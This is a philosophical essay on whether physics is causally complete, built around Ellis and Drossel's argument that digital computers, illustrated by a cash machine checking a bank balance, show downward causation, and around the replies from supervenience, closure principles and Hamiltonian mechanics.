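# Is physics causally complete? The case of the digital computer

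## The question, the terms and a bank balance as the example

The causal completeness of physics is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A sufficient cause is a set of events that together make the effect happen. Where physics gives only probabilities, the thesis requires only that physical causes fix the probability of the effect. Philosophers have argued about the thesis mostly because of its implications for the mind. If physical causes suffice for every movement of a person's body, it is hard to see what a thought could add. Digital computers raise the same difficulty in a simpler case. No equation for the motion of electrons contains a term for a program or an account balance, yet banks and their customers rely on balances to affect what machines do.

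George Ellis, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, and Barbara Drossel, a condensed-matter physicist in Darmstadt, think computers show that the thesis is false. One example in their paper *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) is a cash machine whose program releases money only if the account holds enough and the request is within a limit the customer has agreed with the bank. The balance and the limit are abstract, and Ellis and Drossel think both control the flow of electrons in the bank's computers and in the dispenser. They also accept that the balance has a physical counterpart, possibly the electric polarisation of a ferroelectric material in a distant memory device. People disagree about whether the balance or the material controls the release of banknotes, and about whether these are really alternatives.

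Suppose a bank's computer stores a customer's balance of 120 in eight bits as 01111000 (64 + 32 + 16 + 8). The customer asks for 80. The program pays if the balance is at least 80 and the request is within a daily limit of 100, so it pays, and 40 remains. If the balance were 50, stored as 00110010, the program would refuse the same request. The two bit patterns differ in three places, so the physical difference between the two cases starts with three memory cells. Real banks store larger numbers and run many more checks, but those details don't affect the dispute.

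### The levels of the machine

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, which Ellis and Drossel sort into two hierarchies. The software hierarchy runs from the application program down through programming languages and the operating system to machine code and binary logic. Compilers and interpreters, which are themselves programs, translate the higher levels into the lower ones. The hardware hierarchy runs from networks and whole computers down through processors and memories, gates and transistors to the crystal, its ions and the electrons that move through it. A shorter list of levels is enough to describe one bank withdrawal.

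| Level | What is there | What happens when 120 covers a request for 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Variables and rules | Both conditions hold, so the program goes on to the payment step |
| Machine code | Binary instructions that the processor carries out directly | The processor subtracts 80 from 120 without having to borrow, and skips the jump to the refusal routine |
| Gates | Circuits for AND, OR and NOT | Each condition delivers a 1, and an AND gate turns two 1s into a 1 |
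| Transistors | Electronic switches | A voltage above the threshold switches on the transistor that feeds the dispenser's motor |
| Electrons and ions | Charges and fields in a silicon crystal | Electrons flow |

If the balance is 50, the subtraction goes below zero. The processor records the borrow in a bit, the program jumps to its refusal routine, and the transistor that feeds the motor stays off.

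A computer carries out a rule about money by switching currents in transistors. In the common field-effect type, a layer of oxide insulates one terminal, the gate, from the silicon beneath it. A high enough voltage on the gate attracts electrons that form a conducting channel between two other terminals. Ellis and Drossel state this as a rule that current flows if $V(t) > V_{\text{threshold}}$ and otherwise does not. Whether that rule follows from the equations for the electrons is a separate dispute.

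Microphysics here means the physics of electrons, ions and fields. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) identifies electrons and protons as the lowest level that matters in a computer, because quarks and gluons are irrelevant to the outcome.

### One balance, many physical states

A higher-level variable is a quantity, such as the balance, that has no definition in the vocabulary of microphysics. Its realiser is the physical state that makes it up on a given occasion, such as the charges in eight memory cells. Many different states can realise a balance of 120. A cell that stands for 1 can hold slightly more or less charge. Chips that store bits as charge leak and have to refresh their contents many times a second, so the electrons change while the balance stays the same. Another bank may store the same balance in magnetised material instead of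 charge.

Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, using pain as his example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he thought it very unlikely that humans, reptiles and octopuses share one physical-chemical state whenever they are in pain. Software is a less speculative example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that no single physical process occurs on all the possible hardware that can run a "copy" command. *Software in the natural world* (2024) makes a similar point about a script that executes c=a+b, since one can imagine many microscopic set-ups with exactly the same large-scale behaviour. Each stored 120 is still some physical state on each occasion, but the general type, "a balance of 120", matches no single type of physical state.

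It is less clear what follows from multiple realisability. Ellis and Drossel take it as a key indicator of downward causation, in which higher-level variables cause lower-level events, because any lower-level state will serve as long as it does the job required at the higher level. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim drew nearly the opposite conclusion about pain in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He argued that if pain is a state defined by its causes and effects, each instance of it has exactly the causal powers of its realiser on that occasion, and pain as a general kind is as causally varied as its realisers.

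The computer seems to be a problem for the claim about kinds, because engineers choose memory circuits so that every realiser of 120 has the same effect on the comparison with 80. It isn't a problem for the claim about instances, because at any one time the cells hold one set of charges, and those charges drive the circuit. So multiple realisability alone doesn't decide between the two sides.

### Supervenience

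The technical name for the relation between the balance and the charges is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of shapes and colours as the original, but it sells for much less. So the arrangement supervenes on the microphysics of the canvas, but the price does not.

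The same distinction applies to a bank account. The stored number supervenes on the state of the memory together with the circuits and code that use it, but the debt the bank owes the customer does not. The circuits and code matter because 01111000 is also the standard code for the letter x. An atom-for-atom duplicate of the bank's computer, built for a training room, would also hold 120, but no one would owe money because of it. The subtraction operates on the stored number, so from here on "the balance" means that number.

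Supervenience can hold at one time (synchronic) or across time. Synchronic supervenience means that the balance cannot go from 120 to 50 unless something changes in the hardware. Hardly anyone in the debate denies it. Ellis and Drossel accept it for computers, and Kim considers it the minimum that any physicalist must believe, adding that emergentists seem committed to it too.

Diachronic supervenience is the relation in which the lower-level state at an earlier time fixes the higher-level state at a later time. If this holds, the physical state at noon fixes whether the balance at one minute past is 120 or 40. Ellis and Drossel point out that the usual argument for it needs the extra assumption that the earlier lower-level state fixes the later lower-level state, and they reject that assumption for many computers. The state of the machine alone cannot fix the later balance if the customer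 hasn't yet typed in 80. But the combined state of the machine, the customer and everything else that could reach them within the minute may fix it.

Neither kind of supervenience amounts to causation. A law of physics relates a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so that neither can vary unless the other does. Each supervenes on the other, but it would be odd to conclude that each causes the other.

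### Completeness and closure

Writers who defend "the completeness of physics" or "causal closure" defend several different claims. In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, E. J. Lowe (2000) compared eight formulations, which differ in how much they rule out. Two are by the philosopher David Papineau, and one is very close to Kim's.

| Source | Principle | Does it leave room for a non-physical cause of a physical event? |
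|---|---|---|
| Kim | A physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time | Yes |
| Papineau, 1998 | All physical effects have sufficient physical causes | Yes |
| Papineau, 1993 | Physical causes are enough, by physical law, to fix the chances of all physical effects | Yes |
| Lowe, weaker version | Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at some time | Yes |
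| Lowe, stronger version | It has a sufficient physical cause at every time at which it has any cause | Yes |
| Lowe, chain version | The immediate causes of a physical event, their immediate causes, and so on back, are all physical | Yes, Lowe argues, but not as a link in that chain |
| Strong closure | No physical event has a non-physical cause | No |

The definition of causal completeness given at the start combines Lowe's weaker version with Papineau's allowance for chances, which covers quantum events such as radioactive decay, where no earlier state determines what will happen. Kim's wording is weaker still in one respect, because it omits "sufficient". Barbara Montero points out in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that without this word, a physical cause might be only part of the cause, with something non-physical needed to complete it.

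Completeness allows a payment from the cash machine to have more than one cause. Suppose that the charges in the eight cells, together with the rest of the hardware and the customer's keystrokes, are enough to start the motor. The payment then has a sufficient physical cause, so completeness is satisfied. If the balance is something more than the charges, it might still be a second cause of the payment, just as a bonfire has two sufficient causes if one person lights it with an electric switch and another with a match at the same moment. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

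Lowe describes a less extravagant possibility. Yesterday's deposit, taken purely as electrons and fields, might be sufficient in yesterday's circumstances to cause today's payment by way of the balance. The payment would then have a sufficient physical cause yesterday and a non-physical cause today. It would not be overdetermined, because the deposit would cause it through the balance rather than independently of it. Lowe had in mind a mental event instead of a balance, but the same logic applies.

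Completeness implies that nothing else causes the payment only if we add another premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) uses a ban on systematic overdetermination. Kim uses a principle of causal exclusion, on which an event with a sufficient cause at some time has no other, distinct cause at that time unless it is genuinely overdetermined. Strong closure doesn't need an extra premise because it already forbids the non-physical cause. Lowe objects that this makes strong closure useless as an argument, because anyone who believes in non-physical causes will reject it at once.

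The two theses are easy to confuse. Kim writes that non-physical things may exist as long as they do not "causally meddle with physical events", which is strong closure. On the next page Kim says that closure by itself does not exclude non-physical causes, which is correct given the principle as worded.

There is also trouble with the word "physical". Montero argues that in debates about the mind it should mean "not fundamentally mental". By that standard a number stored in silicon is presumably as physical as a transistor, and it could start a motor without offending even against strong closure. For the cash machine to test anything, "non-physical" has to mean something narrower: outside the vocabulary of microphysics. That is a long way from a ghost in the dispenser. (*Software in the natural world* gives "causal closure" another sense again, for a higher level whose own variables suffice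 for what happens at that level. "Self-contained level" is a less confusing name for this.)

### Fixing, causing and explaining

Someone who asks whether physics accounts for the payment may be asking whether physics determines it. Do the laws, together with the complete microphysical state of the machine and its surroundings at some earlier time, allow only one outcome, or at least fix the chance of each outcome? One can ask this without using the word "cause".

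Whether physics contains all the causes of the payment is a separate question from whether physics fixes the outcome. Even if physics fixes the outcome, the balance could still be one of the causes, as the deposit example shows. And if a random quantum event left the outcome open, that would not give the balance a role in settling it.

A complete record of every electron during one withdrawal would explain how the current got from the keypad to the motor. Without further work, it would not show that a balance of 81 would also have been enough and a balance of 79 would not. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar point in 1984 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit, but an account of the nerves and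 muscles involved covers only one way this can happen.

A defender of physics can answer that the same laws, applied to other starting states, would also yield the results for 81 and 79. On this view, the record is missing a useful grouping of cases but no physical fact. That seems right about what physics determines, but it doesn't settle whether the grouping is part of a good explanation.

Kim distinguishes causes from explanations by stating a separate explanatory version of the closure principle, under which a physical event that has a causal explanation has a physical one. Kim then makes no use of this version. Ellis and Drossel mix the questions more, and their case against completeness combines claims about what earlier states determine, what would happen if the program were different, and what physicists can derive from basic equations. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one could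 be true while the others are false.

### What counts as a cause

People who disagree about the balance often rely on different accounts of causation. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, separates production from dependence. A cause in the productive sense helps to bring about its effect. Charges and currents are the obvious producers of a motor's movement, and it is much less obvious that a number could be one. Kim takes production to be the sense that matters for the problem of mental causation.

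Counterfactual accounts are based on dependence and define causes by what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives David Lewis's definition, on which an event E causally depends on a distinct event C if E would occur if C occurred, and E would not occur if C did not. Lewis tests these conditionals by considering the possible situations that differ least from the actual one. Ellis and Drossel explicitly adopt a counterfactual view. That view supports counting the balance as a cause, because the machine would not have paid if the account had held 50.

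Interventionist accounts replace the imagined alternative with a change that someone could in principle make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces these accounts through the work of Judea Pearl and James Woodward. An intervention alters one variable from outside to see what else changes, much as programmers do when they look for bugs. If a technician overwrites the balance of 120 with 50, without changing the request or the limit, and the machine then refuses the request, the technician has found a cause in this sense.

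An ordinary bank can have production without dependence. Suppose the computer keeps a spare copy of the balance and switches to it only if the main copy fails. Today the main copy works and sends the signal that leads to the payment. Had it failed, the spare would have led to the same payment. The payment therefore does not depend on the main copy, though the main copy produced it. Kim cites such cases as a sign that production is nearer to the core of what people mean by "cause". Others may conclude that both concepts are useful and need no ranking. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of the main theories, finds that none of them gives a complete analysis of causation in other terms, so nobody can settle the status of the balance just by appealing to the correct theory.

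### Three positions, and why computers are the test

Ellis and Drossel hold that physics is causally complete only together with its logical, engineering, psychological and social context, because that whole determines which programs people write and which data they load. They call this strong emergence. In the usual sense of the term, higher-level behaviour is strongly emergent if the lower-level state and laws do not determine it, and weakly emergent if they do.

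Their opponents reply that every event in the machine has a sufficient physical cause. Those who follow Kim add that the balance has no causal powers beyond those of the physical state that realises it.

A third group accepts that physics is complete and still counts the balance as a real cause. Its members often start from non-reductive physicalism, which Menzies (2015) defends for the mind in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*. On that view, mental properties supervene on physical properties without being identical to them, and events have effects in virtue of their mental properties. The view carries over from beliefs to bank balances. This group therefore disagrees with Ellis and Drossel about whether physics is complete, and with Kim's followers about what causal role the balance can have if it is.

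Most of this argument has been about minds, where much of the mechanism is unknown and consciousness raises problems of its own. Ellis and Drossel chose computers because people designed and built them, and so can in principle understand what happens at every level, and because no one suspects that an unknown force is at work in them. An engineer can also load a different program into the same hardware, or change three bits of a balance, and trace the effects down to individual transistors. But people build computers for a purpose, so those people and their purposes are part of a computer's causal history, and Ellis and Drossel make that history part of their case against the completeness of physics.

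## The argument from computer design that physics is incomplete

Ellis and Drossel start from the fact that programs branch. The cash machine's program pays out under some conditions and not others, but the basic equations of physics contain no such instruction. They give a system's later state from its present one. Ellis and Drossel ask how a machine made of particles that obey those equations can follow an "if" instruction, and they conclude from their answer that physics is incomplete.

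### From the program to the gate voltage

Compilers first translate a rule into binary instructions. The vocabulary and syntax change at each step, but the logic stays the same. Ellis and Drossel use the example of Bubblesort, a simple routine that compares neighbouring items in a list, swaps any pair in the wrong order and repeats until nothing needs swapping. Programmers have written it in many languages, and every version sorts a list the same way.

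The processor executes the lowest-level software instructions by applying a voltage $V(t)$ to the gates of particular transistors at times set by a clock. That voltage switches each transistor on or off, so a branch in the program becomes a branch in the path of the current. Loading a different program into the same hardware makes different currents flow. Ellis and Drossel conclude that logical branching governs physical branching.

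The next step needs some mechanics. Physicists describe a system by its Hamiltonian $H$, a function that gives the system's energy in terms of the positions $q$ and momenta $p$ of its parts. The Hamiltonian also fixes how the system evolves. In classical physics the rule is

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q},$$

and in quantum physics the Schrödinger equation has the same role. If $H$ does not itself change with time, the positions and momenta at one moment determine them at every later moment.

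Ellis and Drossel write down a Hamiltonian for the ions and electrons in a transistor. It contains their kinetic energy and the electrical attraction or repulsion between every pair. To model the switch, they add a term for the gate voltage:

$$H_V(t) = \sum_i e\,V(\mathbf{r}_i, t)$$

Here $e$ is the electron's charge and $V(\mathbf{r}_i, t)$ is the electric potential at the position of electron $i$. The gate voltage, a property of the transistor as a whole, sets the potential at each electron. Ellis and Drossel count this as downward causation. The electrons shift until the field of the displaced charge cancels the field from the gate, and this either opens the conducting channel or leaves it closed.

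Since $V(t)$ changes with time, the Hamiltonian does too. Ellis and Drossel infer that the usual theorems guaranteeing a unique outcome do not apply, and that "outcomes are not determined by initial data". On their account, $V(t)$ determines the outcomes, the machine code determines $V(t)$, and people with purposes determine the code. (They also argue that nobody can derive a transistor's behaviour from the basic equations, which is a separate claim.)

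### A pendulum on a changing string

The claim about the theorems is easier to test on an example that Ellis and Drossel cite themselves, a pendulum whose length varies. Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, use it as an analogy for the way a living cell controls the ions and electrons inside it. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *Emergence of time*, give the equation for the angle $\theta$ of a frictionless pendulum of length $L(t)$:

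$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{2}{L}\frac{dL}{dt}\frac{d\theta}{dt} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

The constant $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the length stays the same, the middle term vanishes, leaving the equation of an ordinary pendulum.

Suppose someone releases a pendulum bob from a few degrees off the vertical on a string one metre long. It takes about two seconds to swing across and back. If the person releases it in the same way but then shortens the string to a quarter of a metre, each swing across and back takes about one second, and the bob is soon in a different place from where it would have been. Ellis and Drossel are right that the starting angle and speed, which were the same both times, don't alone determine where the bob goes.

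But the uniqueness theorem still holds. For any given $L(t)$ that varies smoothly and never reaches zero, the equation has exactly one solution for each starting angle and speed. In Ellis and Drossel's own formula in *Emergence of time*, the outcome follows from the initial data and the varying constraint. Similarly, a quantum Hamiltonian that changes with time still produces unitary evolution, which preserves total probability and is reversible in principle. So the changing voltage can't be what makes the electrons' behaviour "no longer unitary", although Ellis and Drossel give another reason for saying so, that the electrons exchange heat with their surroundings.

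This leaves the question of where $L(t)$ comes from. Suppose the string runs over a small pulley and a counterweight of mass $M$ hangs from the other end, so that the counterweight replaces the person's hand. If the bob has mass $m$, and we ignore friction and the mass of the pulley, the length obeys

$$(M+m)\frac{d^2L}{dt^2} = mL\left(\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right)^2 + mg\cos\theta - Mg,$$

while the angle obeys exactly the same equation as before. The bob by itself still has a Hamiltonian that varies with time. The bob and counterweight together have the Hamiltonian

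$$H = \frac{p_L^2}{2(M+m)} + \frac{p_\theta^2}{2mL^2} + MgL - mgL\cos\theta,$$

where $p_L$ and $p_\theta$ are the momenta that go with the length and the angle. Time does not appear in it. The starting length and angle, and the rates at which they are changing, determine all the later motion. They also determine $L(t)$, which anyone studying the bob alone would have to supply from outside. Whether a Hamiltonian varies with time can therefore depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

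### Other charges produce the voltage

The gate voltage works the same way. The potential at an electron in the channel comes from charges elsewhere, on the gate and in the wires and circuits behind it. If we ignore the tiny delay with which changes in the field travel, it is

$$V(\mathbf{r}_i,t) = \sum_k \frac{q_k}{4\pi\varepsilon_0\,|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{R}_k(t)|},$$

where $q_k$ is a charge at position $\mathbf{R}_k(t)$ and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. $V$ varies because the charges move. Once we include those charges in the system, $H_V(t)$ becomes a set of ordinary terms for the forces between pairs of particles, and the formula for those forces is the same at noon as at midnight. The Hamiltonian that Ellis and Drossel start from already has terms of this kind for the particles inside the transistor.

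When the cash machine pays 80 from a balance of 120, the transistor that feeds the motor conducts because charge has arrived on its gate. The AND gate sent that charge in response to signals from the comparison circuits, which were responding to the memory cells and the keypad. Ellis and Drossel describe this as control from a higher level, since the program directs it. But the voltage reaches the transistor from outside, and something outside a transistor is not necessarily at a higher level, since much of what lies outside it is other transistors.

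Ellis and Drossel concede that once a program and all its data are in memory, the later states of the computer are uniquely determined. This fits badly with their argument from $H_V(t)$. The gate voltages keep changing throughout the run, so every working transistor has a time-dependent Hamiltonian. If the outcome can still be determined, time dependence alone can't show that it is undetermined.

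The customer's keystrokes still come from outside the computer, so the system has to be enlarged again. Light travels 18 million kilometres in a minute, and nothing travels faster. The physical state at noon of everything within that distance therefore includes whatever could affect the payment by 12:01. Nobody could measure that state or calculate with it, but completeness is a thesis about causes and doesn't require anyone to do either.

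In *Emergence of time*, Ellis and Drossel accept that the universe as a whole has no higher-level context to act on it, and appeal instead to quantum randomness. Physicists think that quantum fluctuations in the very early universe seeded its later structure, so the initial data would fix the statistics of that structure but not the particular outcome. Unlike the argument about transistors, this one does not involve programs or contracts.

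Ellis also gives a reason to doubt that the enlarged system has a single quantum description. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution. In *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective*, Ellis argues that feedback loops, networks and heat baths are non-linear. He concludes that only local wave functions exist, and that a whole cat does not have one, let alone the universe.

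The inference looks weak. An ordinary pendulum is non-linear, because its equation contains $\sin\theta$, but the equation governing a probability distribution over its possible states is exactly linear. A linear equation for the wave function is likewise compatible with non-linear behaviour in the quantities we observe. Ellis also proposes that large-scale classical surroundings shape how wave functions collapse, which is a more serious threat to completeness. If the microphysical state did not fix those surroundings, microphysics would be incomplete, but a rock in a warm room would presumably be as good an example of this as a computer.

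### Inputs that arrive later

Ellis and Drossel also list cases in which diachronic supervenience fails, because something reaches the computer later or happens by chance.

| Case | What the earlier state of the computer leaves open | How it gets settled |
|---|---|---|
| A program not yet in memory | Which program will run | Someone loads it from a disk or over a network |
| Automatic landing of an aircraft | Height, wind and the positions of other aircraft | Radar, satellite signals and other readings arrive |
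| Training a neural network | The final strengths of its connections | Operators supply examples in a certain order |
| A program that evolves its own solutions | The random number that starts the process | The program reads a clock when it starts |
| A program that branches on radioactive decay | When the detector will respond | An atom decays and emits a particle |
| Any computer in ordinary use | Power cuts and memory errors | The supply fails or a cosmic ray strikes |

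All of these inputs arrive by physical routes. The list shows that a computer is not an isolated system, but neither is a stone on a beach, whose present state doesn't fix where it will be after a child kicks it. *Quantum physics and biology* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a person called Sue, who sees a car accident while walking down the street. It is true that the complete state of Sue's brain beforehand does not determine what Sue will do, but light from the accident reached Sue, and a wider physical description would have included the cars.

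Some of the cases also depend on unpredictability. Ellis and Drossel point out that atmospheric turbulence can be chaotic, so that small differences grow until no forecast is reliable. But a chaotic system can still be deterministic. The pendulum with the counterweight, for example, can move chaotically for most ratios of the two masses, even though its starting state fixes all its later motion.

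Ellis (2020) argues in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* that infinity never occurs in physical reality, so no starting position or speed can be infinitely precise. *Emergence of time* adds that an exact value would contain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible if the universe has a finite density of information. If this is right, even classical physics leaves the outcome of a chaotic process open, which would be an important result about determinism. But an imprecise starting state would presumably lead to a range of possible outcomes, and the argument gives no reason to think that a bank balance determines which one occurs.

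The definition of completeness already allows for radioactive decay. Suppose an atom has a half-life of one hour, and the cash machine refuses payment if the atom decays within the hour. Physics fixes the chance of a refusal at one half, which is all completeness requires. Completeness would fail if the chance depended on which program read the detector and no physical difference explained this. Ellis and Drossel don't suggest this happens.

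### A referee's objections

Ellis and Drossel printed an anonymous referee's criticism of the argument with their replies. The referee agreed that computers receive inputs that disrupt diachronic supervenience, but saw no reason to think that these inputs are abstract. The referee said that physical processes accompany every input, at every level of the hardware. Ellis and Drossel replied that this is "indeed what happens", but that the logical hierarchy drives the physical one. As proof, they proposed changing the algorithm, entering the new code and checking that different electron flows result.

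That test can't decide between the two views. Entering new code changes the charges in memory, and the referee would also expect different charges to produce different currents. To favour Ellis and Drossel, an experiment would have to change the algorithm without changing anything physical, which they rule out by accepting synchronic supervenience.

Ellis and Drossel also consider a referee's suggestion that a purely physical account is enough, and that we fail to derive the higher-level models from microphysics because of human limitations. They answer that a computer processes symbols without anyone interpreting them. Once the rules are in place, a misplaced bracket has its effect whether or not the user understands why. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that programs exist only in users' minds. It is a weaker answer to the referee, because we would expect a physical mechanism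 to work without an interpreter.

The referee then asked whether, in the cash machine example, the physical properties of the memory control the payment and the data merely express constraints on what can happen, as arithmetic limits how many equal shares one can make from a bag of sweets. Ellis and Drossel reply that changing the customer's agreed limit changes the flow of electrons, which makes the limit a cause on their counterfactual view of causation. They add that the limit depends on the bank's assessment of whether the customer will repay an overdraft, so it results from an economic process and not from logic alone.

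It doesn't yet make physics incomplete, since the payment may also have a sufficient physical cause. To conclude that physics is incomplete, Ellis and Drossel would need something like Kim's exclusion principle, but in the same paper they argue against Kim's use of exclusion.

### From top-down causation to interlevel closure

Ellis's earlier paper, *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012), makes a claim that is easier to accept. Ellis counts one quantity as a cause of another if changing the first reliably changes the second in a given context. The same computer gives different outputs when it runs a word processor and a photo editor, so by this definition the software is a cause of the output. Ellis also lists the laws of physics as a cause. He writes that top-down causation works through those laws by constraining lower-level interactions, and that it does not contradict "the causal powers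 of the underlying micro physics". Someone who thinks physics is complete could agree with most of this.

*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) describes several of Ellis's types of top-down causation mathematically. It represents one type by dynamics that "mesh" between levels, which roughly means that letting the microscopic state evolve and then grouping it into a higher-level state gives the same result as grouping first and then letting the higher-level state evolve. Meshing does not require a gap in the lower-level laws. The paper sets aside the philosophical question of what more is necessary for causation.

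By 2019 Ellis was drawing a stronger conclusion from constraints. Ellis and Kopel say that physical laws give a unique outcome if the constraints on a system are fixed, but that the uniqueness theorems do not apply if biological conditions make the constraints vary. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) concludes that lower-level physics is not causally closed, because outcomes depend on how the constraints change. One of its examples is the voltage across an ion channel, a molecular pore that opens and closes in a cell membrane. The reply about the transistor also applies here, because other ions and molecules produce that voltage.

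In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, Ellis proposes that causal closure holds across several levels together. A set of levels is closed if the laws at each level and the influences between levels determine the system's future from suitable initial data. The traditional view, on which everything follows from the lowest level, is a special case of this definition, but Ellis argues that real machines do not fit it. He suggests that a computer is approximately closed over the levels from transistors up to the whole machine, provided we treat outside influences as inputs and nothing extraordinary happens. He adds that the range should perhaps extend to global society, because people's purposes affect what computers do.

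Ellis's example of society acting on particles is the coronavirus pandemic, which grounded aircraft and so changed the paths of the billions of particles in them. But adding society to the description adds billions of people and their surroundings as well as a higher level. A physicist could add the same people and surroundings and describe them only as particles. The higher level would contribute something more only if two cases with the same complete microphysical state differed in what happened next, or in the chances of what happened next. Ellis's examples compare cases in which the microphysical states also differ.

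Ellis has kept the main claim in later work. The 2024 paper repeats that the internal state of a computer does not determine its later state, because users and networks keep supplying new information. In *Reality goes beyond physics*, Ellis applies the idea to chess. The rules control how people move chess pieces all over the world, although they are not made of wood or steel and exert no electrical force. They have lasted since the end of the fifteenth century, far longer than any player. Ellis imagines a reductionist replying that the rules are nothing but brain states. One could reject that reply and still think that each move has a sufficient physical cause, and in Ellis's own account a move happens through neural connections, electrical signals and muscles.

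### Laws, starting states and design

Ellis and Drossel have a better argument available, which doesn't depend on time-dependent Hamiltonians. The laws of physics alone do not imply that any particular event will happen. Newton's laws are compatible with a solar system of eight planets or eighty. To get a definite prediction, we also need a starting state, and a computer's starting state is very unusual.

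A sorting routine might take up 100 bytes, or 800 bits. If each bit were set at random, the chance of getting that exact sequence would be about 1 in $7 \times 10^{240}$. Other sequences would also sort a list, but working programs would still be extremely rare among random sequences. Ellis and Drossel add that no law of physics necessarily produces the logic of Bubblesort. We also cannot find the result of a computation by asking which result minimises physical energy. As Ellis wrote in 2012, the physics of the hardware limits the speed of a computation but leaves the choice of program and data open.

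So the laws allow this state, along with many others, but did not select it. People did much of the selecting. Engineers tried different ways of adding impurities to silicon and etching circuits on it, and kept the ones that worked. Programmers wrote a rule to protect the bank's money. The customer and the bank agreed on a limit. There were no digital computers a hundred years ago, and it is hard to see how anyone could explain why they exist now without mentioning what people wanted them for.

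If "physics" means only the laws, physics is incomplete even for the Moon's orbit, which also depends on the Moon's earlier position and velocity. But the usual completeness thesis is about physical causes, which include earlier events and states. Ellis and Drossel conclude that only physics together with its social and engineering context is complete. This would count against the thesis if some part of that context were more than further physical events and had an effect that those events were not sufficient to cause.

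The obvious candidates for events without sufficient physical causes are the decisions of the people involved. But then the computer is no longer a simpler test than the mind, because the argument now depends on how a programmer came to write one rule instead of another. Anyone who already thinks that decisions lack sufficient physical causes will find a gap in the history of the payment, while others will see a long series of physical events, some of them in people's brains.

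The length of the history doesn't make the present state insufficient either. The computer in the training room is an atom-for-atom duplicate of the bank's. No customer's deposit put the 120 in its memory, but if a trainee types the same request under the same conditions, it will go through the same steps and send the same signal to a dispenser. (Any quantum events would have the same chances in both machines.) The deposit and the design affect today's payment through the state they left behind. They matter mainly because they explain why such an improbable arrangement of matter exists, which a list of its charges would not.

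Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, try to turn this sort of history into something measurable. Their assembly theory assigns each object an assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps that could build it from basic units, where each step can reuse anything already made. Taxol, a complex molecule found in the bark of the Pacific yew, has an index of 23. Cronin and Walker argue that the number of possible products grows so quickly with each step that an undirected process will make very few copies of any complicated one. They estimate the highest index that we should expect to detect without selection as

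$$a_M = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(N_T/M)}{\ln(1+b)} \right\rfloor - 1,$$

where $N_T$ is the number of objects in the sample, $M$ is the number of identical copies needed for detection and $b$ measures how many new possibilities each step opens up. The brackets mean rounding down. With $10^{20}$ molecules, a detection limit of 10,000 copies and $b = 12$, the formula gives 13. That is not an independent prediction, because Cronin and Walker chose $b$ to match the highest index found in samples of non-living origin. They then extrapolate to a sample with as many molecules as there are atoms in the observable universe, where the limit is still only about 71.

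For Cronin and Walker, the causes of an object are the structures on a shortest path to making it. This makes the idea that a computer could not have come about by chance somewhat more precise, although so far they have measured only molecules. They mention that even a pencil depends on industries on several continents. But they regard top-down causation as a feature of some of our descriptions rather than as fundamental, and think it leads to paradoxes about supervenience.

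Cronin and Walker also say that a molecule's assembly index is a function of its quantum state and adds no information to quantum mechanics. If the same held for computers, the index would be a fact about the machine's physical state and not a further influence on it. They are not defending the completeness of physics, however, since they think that current physics has no concept of cause and that the future is open. Their measure also has little to do with any particular payment, because it counts the steps in the shortest possible construction, whatever the makers did, and a memory that holds 120 presumably takes about as many steps to build as one that holds 50.

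## The case that physics is causally complete

The objections to Ellis and Drossel's argument show at most that computers give us no reason to think physics is incomplete. Defenders of completeness still need evidence that physics is complete. They draw it from the history of physics and physiology and from the modern theory of particles and fields.

### Conservation of energy and the search for vital forces

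In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau (2005) defends the thesis that every physical effect that has a sufficient and immediate cause has a sufficient and immediate physical cause. The word "immediate" rules out Lowe's possibility that yesterday's deposit causes today's payment through a non-physical balance. Few subjects have a principle like this. Biology doesn't, because some biological effects have non-biological causes, such as the meteorite that helped to kill off the dinosaurs. Papineau thinks that physics has one, and that we know this from experience rather than logic.

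How strongly conservation laws support causal completeness depends on which quantities are conserved. Descartes thought that the universe conserves mass times speed, regardless of direction. A mind could then change a particle's direction without breaking the law. Leibniz replaced Descartes's quantity with kinetic energy and momentum, and momentum includes direction. If something turns an electron of mass $m$ and speed $v$ through a right angle, the electron's energy stays the same but its momentum changes by $\sqrt{2}\,mv$, so something else has to recoil. Leibniz also held that bodies act on each other only by impact, which left no role for a mind in moving them.

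Newton's physics allowed forces that act without impact, and early Newtonians accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists concluded that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. This conservation law restricted mental forces but did not rule them out. A mental force could take kinetic energy from a particle, store it as potential energy and give it back later, as long as it followed strict laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) describes the phrase "nervous energy" as a relic of this idea.

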